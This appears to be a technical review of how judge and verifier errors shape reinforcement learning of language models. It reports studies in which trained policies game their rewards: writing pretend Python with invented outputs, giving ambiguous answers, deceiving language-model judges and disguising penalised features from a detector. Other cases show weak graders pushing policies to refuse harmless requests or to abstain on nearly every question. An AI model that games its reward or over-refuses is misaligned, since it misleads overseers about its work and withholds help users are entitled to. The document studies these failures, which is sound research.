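A judge will usually give the same response the same label each time. If it consistently accepts a particular wrong answer, the policy earns the reward every time it writes that answer, so the error never averages out. Training can then produce a policy whose answers the judge always accepts, even though they are often wrong.

### Precision as a ceiling

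The previous section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight b multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / b), then rescales the results. For random errors, the reward in this formula is the effective reward. A judge that never changes its verdict on a response gives a reward of exactly 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it, so the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/b), whether the response is good or bad. As b approaches 0, this factor grows without limit, so the probability of the rejected responses approaches 0 and the accepted responses keep the proportions they had in the starting model.

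If p is the share of good responses at the start, and FN and FP are the judge's error rates, then

final share of good responses = p(1 − FN) / (p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP)

This is the judge's precision on the starting model. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the best policy approaches this restricted version of the starting model as the penalty goes to zero. They mainly study resampling, where a system draws responses until the judge accepts one, and show that its accuracy equals the same precision. The worked numbers and the comparison with random errors below are illustrations and don't come from their paper.

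Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so its precision is 90/135, or 67%. The judge then accepts every response the best policy writes, but only 67% of them are good. If the errors were random but had the same rates, J would be 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the share of good responses would approach 100%.

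| b | Truly good, fixed verdicts | Judge approves | Truly good, random errors | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 54% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 67% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% |

With a strong penalty, training against either judge produces almost equally good policies, so the results would barely show which kind of error the judge makes. Dorner and colleagues prove something similar for resampling, where accuracy with a few samples doesn't determine accuracy with many.

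Each prompt has its own ceiling, which is lower for harder prompts. With the same judge, the ceiling is 95% on a prompt where half the starting responses are good and 15% on a prompt where 1% are good. If a training set contains equal numbers of these two kinds of prompt, the best policy is right about 55% of the time. But a developer who pooled the starting responses to all the prompts would measure a precision of 86%, because most accepted responses come from the easy prompts.

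A fixed error can also eliminate honest abstentions in the question-answering model with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. If the judge accepts even one wrong answer that the policy can write, that answer earns +1 and an abstention earns 0, so the best policy stops abstaining on that question as the penalty shrinks.

Taking a majority vote over several of the judge's verdicts may not help, because repeated verdicts on the same response are not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that voting lowers the highest precision resampling can reach whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

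The formula applies when the penalty is very small but not zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective does not depend on the starting model. Any policy that writes only accepted responses is then optimal, even if all of its responses are wrong, and the course of training determines which of these policies results.

The course of training can matter even with a penalty. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which in theory has the same effect as a smaller penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two approaches reached similar scores from a learned reward model, but replacing the reference gave a significantly higher true reward.

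### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied real training runs by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answer, they could track the oracle reward (the reward a perfect judge would have given) while the policy trained on the flawed reward. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new questions.

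Some of the planted rules rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. Other rules accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth, or any answer that contained a chosen word. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 fresh questions after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
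| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
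| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three kinds of damage. One is a delay, in which the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as good as it would with a perfect verifier. They put random errors and the formatting rules in this group, although two OLMo runs were still 9 and 13 points behind when training stopped.

The rules that accepted near misses caused a plateau, in which the true reward rises and then levels off too low. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. All four answers to a question then earned the same reward, so training stalled. The policy had learned to get close to the right answer, but exact answers earned no more reward than close ones.

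Some of the progress before the plateau may be superficial. Untrained Qwen answered 20.6% of questions correctly at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its more likely outputs. With the "Certainly" rule, it reached 64.3%, only 11 points above its untrained score at the lower temperature.

In a collapse, the true reward falls, often to almost nothing. With the "python" rule, the policies learned to write a short Python program, which was never run, followed by an invented output. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.054. With the "Certainly" rule, the policy started its response with the word and then did the arithmetic mostly as before.

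The precision formula would not have predicted this collapse. If 20% of the starting outputs were correct and another 2% were wrong answers containing "python", the verifier's precision would have been 91%. The trained policies were right at most 2% of the time. The formula assumes that training can adjust each response separately, but in practice habits spread from one question to the next. Writing pretend code earns the reward on every question, so it is probably much easier to learn than accurate arithmetic.

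The same three outcomes appeared in runs with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. But they depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python", so the "python" rule did not harm it. Under the rule that accepted near misses, it did worse than the base models, and its performance collapsed at most of the tolerances tested. It could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses gave it little to learn.

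### Which rewarded habits do damage?

To explain why "python" did so much more harm than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues introduced a quantity called conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain t

where the true advantage is the one that a perfect verifier would give. If a group contains two correct and two wrong answers, their true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A phrase that appears only in a wrong answer has −1. A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others, even if the phrase itself does nothing.

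They then looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs before training. They chose about 60 and trained a separate model for each, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the general pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
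| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that correlated with correct answers led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. "To the result" occurs naturally in the middle of a sum, so the policy used it constantly and still did the sum. Phrases that correlated with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" correlated with wrong answers about as strongly, but it was half as common and gradually disappeared during training.

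"Let me verify" faded even though it earned the full reward whenever it appeared. Starting frequency probably matters because the phrase competes with correct arithmetic. A phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42% of groups of four, and one with a frequency of 5.9% in about 22%. If correct answers spread first, nearly every response earns the reward and the phrase no longer has an advantage. This explanation is inferred from the results, and a comparison between two phrases with one run each is weak evidence. A low starting frequency doesn't guarantee safety, since Egashira and colleagues also report complete collapse from a very low initial false positive rate.

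A similar competition would explain the results when the triggers worked only some of the time. When a wrong answer containing "python" earned the reward 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At the start, pretend code earned an average reward of 0.8, while actually doing the arithmetic earned about 0.2. Doing the arithmetic could eventually earn about 0.9, so it became the better strategy for a policy that still did it. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the policies did not exploit the rule.

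Some error patterns are also hard for a policy to learn to trigger. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the policies usually failed to exploit the error, and it only delayed training. The exception was a range near 300 tokens, about the length the policy's answers would have had anyway.

### How a smaller error region did more harm

The rule for near misses accepted answers on both sides of the truth. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo.

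Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. If a policy's answers are centred on 100 and vary by up to 5 in either direction, they are always accepted, so the flawed reward doesn't push the policy away from the correct answer. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, about half of those answers are rejected, but none would be if they were centred on 105, so the reward favours overestimating.

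The same could happen with behaviour categories. A judge that is sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict about what counts as an abstention may do less harm than one that is wrong less often but always in the same direction.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional correct rewards could repair the damage. They used the perfect verifier at regular intervals and the flawed one for the other steps. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten overcame most of the plateaus but only slightly slowed the "python" collapse. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

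In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to answer correctly in the same response. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so only the steps scored by the perfect verifier still changed the policy.

Using a perfect verifier on some steps could be expensive for behaviour categories, where the closest thing to one is a careful human reader. Each step in these experiments used 256 responses. Over 500 steps, having people label the responses in one step out of ten would require 12,800 labels, and one out of two would require 64,000.

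### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

If the verifier is wrong only about particular questions, the policy can learn the wrong answer to each of them, but it has no general trick to learn, such as adding "Certainly".

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this with mathematics problems whose answer key was wrong. They started with data from *Spurious Rewards*, which had used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the key and found that training on it came within 5 points of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked these answers with GPT-5 and by hand, found that some were right, and removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

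They then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO. When every label was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier, more favourable result to the correct labels hidden in the data. But if the loss grows steadily with the share of wrong labels, 16.4% correct labels would improve the result by only one or two points, so other differences between the experiments probably mattered too.

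The model earned about two and a half times as much reward with the wrong labels as with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model's existing mistakes and gives it little incentive to produce other answers. When they allowed several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

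On a mislabelled question, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one, so J is negative for that question. The model's single-attempt accuracy on new problems still rose above its starting level. It could earn rewards on the training questions by repeating specific mistakes, but those mistakes didn't carry over to every new problem, and it also learned useful things, such as the answer format.

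Labels unrelated to the question did more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random answers as the key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The model could rarely match them, so most of the signal must have come from accidental matches. A single match in a group of 16 has a very large effect, as a single false flag does, however poor the reasoning behind it.

Human mistakes caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query, and corrected them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original 600 examples than when trained on the corrected set.

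These errors were in the answer key, but a general judge without a key could give the same rewards if it tends to make the same mistakes as the policy. This is most likely when the two models come from the same family. The judge would then be most likely to accept the mistakes that the policy makes most often.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found a much milder effect when the verifier's errors occurred naturally instead of being planted. Each MBPP task comes with only a few tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or only the added tests as the reward, with five random seeds for each.

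The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But when Zhang scored both sets of models with the added tests on 292 new tasks, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

The result is less reassuring because the models learned so little. Both versions improved by only two or three points on new MBPP tasks and by less than two on a second set, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the total gain. The added tests also have faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed that 48% were wrong.

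The policy didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more as training went on. About 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests in the first quarter of training, and about 15.2% did in the last quarter, a difference small enough to be chance. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no increase either, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points. There may have been no general trick to find, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs on the task that produced the most lasting errors were different.

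This is close to what the precision formula implies. Good and bad programs that pass the tests earn the same reward, so training makes both more common without changing their ratio. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones, almost the same share as during training. The check also helped predict which tasks would have the problem, as its ranking of the tasks had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false positives during training.

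The weak tests probably did less damage than Zhu and Kang's wrong labels because the tests still accepted most correct programs, whereas a wrong label denies the policy its reward for a correct answer.

### When the judge penalises an innocent feature

False flags can also follow a pattern, as when the judge mistakes every legitimate edit to a faulty test for cheating. Suppose 10% of an agent's honest runs include such an edit, these runs are otherwise no more successful than the rest, and each flag subtracts 1 point from the reward. By the exponential formula with b = 0.25, training would reduce their share of honest runs from 10% to about 0.2%, so the agent would almost stop repairing faulty tests. If the same number of false flags were spread randomly across honest runs, each run would lose 0.1 points on average and the share with legitimate edits would stay at 10%.

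The best evidence that a policy drops a penalised feature comes from the formatting experiments of Egashira and colleagues. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained the formula marker, the policy first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as usual. The verifier gave these answers a reward of 0 instead of a negative reward, but that is enough to discourage them whenever another answer in the group gets 1.

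In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to fail. A policy can therefore learn to disguise a falsely flagged feature instead of dropping it, and an agent that learned to hide its legitimate edits would be harder to supervise.

The policy needs an acceptable alternative for any of this to happen. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there and can't improve. With category rewards, though, the policy may still be able to earn reward by giving a response that gets a different label. The policy that Yue and Vance trained did this when it learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states.

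Dropping a useful habit does harm, unlike dropping a formatting marker. None of these studies tested false accusations of cheating during an agent's training. A fall in the judge's error rate could also hide the damage. In the English experiment, the verifier wrongly rejected almost every correct answer at first, but its false negative rate fell quickly once the policy changed how it wrote. If false flags became rarer in the same way, a developer might conclude that the judge suited the policy well, when the policy had stopped doing something legitimate.

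## What happened when language models supplied the categories in training?

Most of the experiments in the last two sections deliberately added errors to a perfect verifier. A real judge makes errors that nobody planned, and researchers usually don't know the true label of every trajectory. Several projects have trained policies on verdicts from a language model, and the most informative ones changed only the judge between training runs.

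### Complying and refusing

In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built a reward for training a chatbot to help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Every request in their training set has a target response type. "Comply" covers harmless requests, including ones that only touch on something harmful, such as a request to classify an offensive text. "Hard refusal" covers requests such as those for advice on committing a crime, where the model should ideally apologize briefly and say it can't help. "Soft refusal" covers requests from people who talk about harming themselves, where the model should acknowledge how they feel but decline to describe methods.

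The grader, a language model, does not choose among these types. It reads the response and answers yes or no to statements about it, such as whether it contains an apology, judgmental language or disallowed content. There are 21 statements in all. Mu and colleagues split the task up in this way because they had noticed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions than on one broad rating. The reward is

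total reward = preference model's score + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is usually the probability that the grader gives to "yes" for statement i, and wᵢ is a weight. Some of the φᵢ combine several statements into the probability that the response belongs to one of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality to each request and adjusted the weights until better responses scored higher.

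They also tried a version much closer to a category reward, with fixed rewards of +1 for an ideal response, +1/3 for an acceptable one with stylistic flaws, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 for disallowed content. Policies trained with fixed rewards generally refused more harmless requests than policies trained with fitted weights, though some were also safer.

With the fitted weights and the largest grader, the results were good. Members of the team compared three models without knowing which was which:

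| Training | Responses with disallowed content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Safety data labelled by people | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Grader's reward | 2.7% | 3.0% |

A policy that had learned to fool its grader should score worse with a different classifier. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, the grader classified 96.0% of the policy's responses as free of disallowed content, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 95.2% that way. The two classifiers could share some errors, but these results show no sign that the policy was exploiting the grader.

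### What a weaker grader did to the policy

Mu and colleagues then replaced the grader with smaller models, the smallest trained with about 0.001% of the largest one's compute. The table gives each grader's average accuracy on the yes-or-no statements and the ranking error rate, or the share of comparisons in which a flawed response scored higher than the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on statements | Ranking errors, comply | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, hard refusal |
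|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 43.8% | 32.7% | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Small | 68.1% | 17.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Large | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These accuracies are hard to interpret because many of the statements are rarely true. On whether a response contained disallowed content, the smallest grader was right 7.4% of the time and the next one 92.5%. Those figures add up to 99.9%, about what they would if one grader always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no". The second grader may therefore have been no better at recognising disallowed content than the first. The large grader's score may also be slightly inflated, because Mu and colleagues had tuned its prompts on the same hand-labelled responses.

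The ranking error rates are much lower than expected from the graders' accuracies. The medium grader was right only 29% of the time about whether a response said that the model couldn't help, yet it caused few ranking errors. This is probably because the weights were fitted. If a grader tends to answer a question wrongly, the fitting procedure can reverse the sign of that question's weight. This correction isn't possible when a designer fixes the reward for each label in advance.

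Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests but were about as safe, so a developer who tested only for safety would have seen little difference between the graders. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mostly encouraged refusal. The ranking errors fit that explanation, because the smallest grader misranked a third of the comparisons on harmless requests but only a twentieth of those that called for a hard refusal.

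The style of the refusals showed a different pattern. It was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and better again with the largest. A policy that refuses nearly everything gets a lot of training in refusing politely, so measuring style alone could also have made the weakest grader look good.

The large grader was also much more accurate on some statements than others. It was right 98.3% of the time about whether a response expressed an inability to help, but only 82.9% of the time about whether it complied fully. Full compliance required a response to be "complete and accurate", so a category that seems to describe only visible behaviour also depended on whether the content was true.

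Misclassification can also enter this scheme before the policy writes anything. A program assigned each request its target type, and people who labelled the same requests agreed with it on 85% of those it marked "comply", 90% of those it marked "hard refusal" and 96% of those it marked "soft refusal". They disagreed with it on about 250 of the training requests marked for hard refusal. If the program wrongly marks a request for refusal, the reward favours refusing over helping, however accurately the grader classifies the responses. The error affects every response to that request, every time it comes up, so it does not average out. Mu and colleagues did not test how much of the remaining over-refusal came from these labels.

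### Correct, abstaining or wrong

The question-answering model in earlier sections, with its rewards of +1, 0 and −1, has a real counterpart in the work of Wei and colleagues. They trained several models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. A judge compared each answer with a reference answer. In the evaluation, the judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on new CRAG questions. In some rows, the figures for correct answers and abstentions follow from the other scores by arithmetic.

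| Rewards (correct / abstaining / wrong) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| +1 / −1 / −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| +1 / −0.5 / −1 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +1 / +0.5 / −1 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| +1 / 0 / −1, with a rule instead of the judge | 0.0% | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The three-way reward more than halved the share of wrong answers and produced more correct ones than before training. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the policy abstained 84.5% of the time. The results were similar when two other language models graded the answers, with the share of wrong answers ranging from 18.2% to 20.2%. This suggests that the results don't depend much on small differences between judges, but all three judges could share the same mistakes.

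The middle rows also suggest roughly how much a judge's random errors might matter. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% raised the share of wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points. The errors of Judge A, the fairly good hypothetical judge from an earlier section, lowered the threshold from 50% to 41.5%, about a third as far. If the effect is proportional, those errors would add two or three wrong answers per 100 questions.

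### A rule that led the policy to stop answering

The last row of the table gives the most direct comparison of two verifiers under a three-way reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule, the policy abstained on nearly every question. They conclude that the verifier's quality matters as much as the reward's design.

They don't describe the rule, but rules of this kind usually reject correct answers with unexpected wording, and that would be enough to cause the collapse. Suppose the rule always recognises an abstention, never accepts a wrong answer and rejects a share FN of the correct ones. A rejected answer earns −1, so if the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

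p(1 − FN) − (1 − p(1 − FN)) = 2p(1 − FN) − 1

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

p > 0.5 / (1 − FN)

If the rule rejects 10% of correct answers, the model should answer when it is more than 56% sure. If it rejects 30%, the threshold rises to 71%. If it rejects half, no question is worth answering, even when the model is certain.

A rule could easily be that strict on this material. One question in CRAG is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for best album, and the reference answer is a full sentence explaining that she has been nominated twice but has never won. The model answered "0". The judge accepted this, but a program that compares the two texts would reject it.

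In the arithmetic experiments, a policy whose verifier rejected a certain format mostly dropped the format and kept learning. Here the policy could avoid the penalty more easily by abstaining. A verifier's false negatives may therefore do more damage when the reward scheme includes a safe category. They would have done less damage here if the reward for a wrong answer had been 0, but then the model would have had no incentive to abstain.

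The false negatives may not explain the whole collapse. A policy that answers no question correctly has stopped answering even easy ones, and some of those presumably have one-word answers that a rule can match. Abstention also tends to spread from one question to the next, which may explain the rest of the collapse.

### Did misclassification cause the collapse into abstention?

*KARL* traced excessive abstention to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The accuracy of its Llama policy fell early in training with the three-way reward on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. In the worst case, with 64 questions per update, the policy soon abstained on every question. The rewards within each group were then equal, so the policy could no longer learn.

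A perfect judge would not have prevented this, because it would also have favoured the abstentions in those groups. *KARL* used the same judge, Llama-3.3-70B, with several rewards, and only the fixed three-way reward led to the collapse. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the policy instead never abstained.

The judge could still have made the problem worse. *KARL* does not report how often it was wrong, but notes that reference answers in such datasets often leave out valid ways of putting the answer. If the judge follows its instructions and treats the reference as the whole truth, it will reject some correct answers. In a group of eight with one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, each abstention has an advantage of +0.54 if the judge labels them all correctly. If it rejects the correct answer, the advantage rises to +1.29, and the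 update pushes more than twice as hard towards abstaining.

Some of the abstention also made sense given the rewards. The three-way reward gave the following results on NaturalQuestions with the best batch size found in a search. The last column adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one.

| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
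| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama, *KARL*'s reward | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen, *KARL*'s reward | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |

The Qwen policy that abstained 83% of the time scored higher by this count than the one trained with the improved reward. *KARL* ranks the second higher because it uses a different measure of reliability, which gives abstention less credit. A designer who finds the first policy too cautious should change the reward values, since a more accurate judge would still reward the policy for abstaining on questions it would probably get wrong.

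### A reward that depends on the whole group

The improved reward depends on whether any of the eight answers to a question is correct. If at least one is, the question counts as solvable, correct answers earn 1 point, and both wrong answers and abstentions lose 1 point. If none is, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1 point. Early in training, half of the questions use a simple right-or-wrong reward so that the policy keeps trying to answer. Later, all of them use the improved reward.

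The scheme avoided the early collapse, but it makes the judge's individual mistakes more costly. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions, and the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers at random. The chance that it accepts at least one of the six is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

In about a quarter of such groups, then, both abstentions lose a point instead of gaining one, even though the judge labelled them correctly. If the judge instead rejects the only correct answer, the question counts as unsolvable and the policy gains a point for each abstention.

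An experiment with smaller groups shows the possible effect of the second kind of mistake. With four answers per question instead of eight, the policy often gave no correct answer to questions it could solve, so the scheme wrongly treated them as unsolvable. A model that is right 20% of the time gives no correct answer in 41% of groups of four and 17% of groups of eight. With the smaller groups, the abstention rate rose from 40.6% to 56.8% and accuracy fell from 42.7% to 32.2%. A judge that missed correct answers would produce the same wrong label, although here the mislabelling came from chance in sampling, and smaller groups also make GRPO's comparisons noisier.

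### Answers that fit two labels

*KARL* also reports a case in which the policy did exploit its judge. When the judge, a language model, had to choose among all three labels, the policy learned to give ambiguous answers. The judge could count an ambiguous answer as correct if it contained the right information and as an expression of uncertainty if it did not, so the policy avoided the penalty for being wrong.

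Such an answer earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it averages p, compared with an average of 2p − 1 for a plain answer and 0 for an abstention.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Abstention | Ambiguous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | +0.7 |

An ambiguous answer earns more reward than either behaviour the designer wanted, unless the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. *KARL* does not report how often the policy gave ambiguous answers or how quickly it learned to.

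This is partly an error by the judge and partly a gap in the definitions. The policy gained because the label for a hedged answer depended on whether its guess turned out to be right. Labelling every hedged answer as an abstention would have removed the incentive, and so would grading every one as right or wrong. A written rule for hedged answers could have prevented the problem, if the judge had followed it.

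*KARL* solved the problem by having a program, instead of the judge, identify abstentions. The program labels any response that contains a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention. The language model then decides whether the remaining responses match the reference answer. One response described a library database in some detail and then added that the model didn't know the database's specific type. The new procedure labels this response an abstention and gives it 0.

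The program will miss abstentions that are worded unusually, and the judge will then probably mark them as wrong answers. This error is fairly harmless, because the policy can avoid it by using a standard phrase. But the policy then expresses uncertainty in more uniform language, which the designer may not want.

Wei and colleagues' judge had a similarly narrow task, since its prompt only allows it to score an answer 1 or 0 for whether it agrees with the reference answer. These two projects are the closest real examples of a three-category reward, but neither final system relied on a general judge to recognise all three categories or to assess an answer without a reference answer. Their success is therefore weak evidence that such a judge would be good enough.

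### Judges of overall quality

A judge has more discretion when there is no reference answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on ordinary chatbot requests, with a judge scoring each response from 0 to 9 for overall quality. These are scores rather than behaviour categories, but the study has the unusual advantage that the researchers could compare every other judge with one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose scores they treated as correct.

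The first judges were Qwen3 models without further training. When the 14-billion-parameter version gave its score directly, its agreement with the gold judge was 41.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Agreement rose to 60.9 when the model was given a list of criteria that the gold judge had written for each request. The policy improved very little when trained with one of these judges, even one that reasoned before scoring.

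They then trained the judges on about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores, which raised the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement to 87.8. After this training, the judges were no longer general in the sense used here. Some gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's. They trained three small models as policies, each for up to 1,200 steps.

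All the policies trained with direct-scoring judges performed poorly by the end of training. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor the gold judge's written criteria solved the problem.

The judges that reasoned seemed to do much better. With these judges, the gold judge's scores for the policies kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The reasoning judge could even be much smaller, with 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion.

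But Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had earned these scores by deceiving language-model judges, including the gold judge. The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a score of 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Several changes to the gold judge's prompt did not fix the problem.

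This result makes the reasoning judges' apparent success less impressive, because it shows that they copied the gold judge closely, including its blind spots. If the researchers had relied on the gold judge's scores, they would have reported a large improvement. A shorter run could also have looked safe, because the policies' scores had not yet risen rapidly at 500 steps, the length of the arithmetic experiments in the previous section.

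The training conditions were unusually favourable to exploitation. The runs were long and had no KL penalty by default. The reward was also an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so the policy could increase its reward a little by making a high score slightly more likely. With a fixed reward for each label, the policy has fewer small gains to exploit, because small changes in the judge's confidence often leave the label unchanged. None of these studies tested whether this slows exploitation.

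Exploitation can also develop gradually. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on written criteria and found that, under a weak judge, the undeserved share of newly earned credit grew from 39% to 65%. In other projects, policies have collapsed into giving nearly empty answers because the judge accepted them.

### When the category itself is wrong

Training can also go wrong when the judge applies every definition correctly. Mu and colleagues saw this with human annotators, some of whom preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The annotators' instructions did not define a useful referral, so the error occurred even though they had read the responses correctly. A language model with the same instructions could have made the same choice every time.

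Their first attempt to train on human safety labels failed for a related reason, producing a model that refused every harmless request in their evaluation. The instructions called for varied responses but did not specify how many harmless requests should come with an example of a bad refusal, and only about a third did. The preference model trained on these labels gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. More careful labelling of the original responses would not have solved the problem. After the team added low-ranked refusals to the examples for all the harmless requests, the preference model distinguished refusals from helpful answers well enough to train a usable policy.

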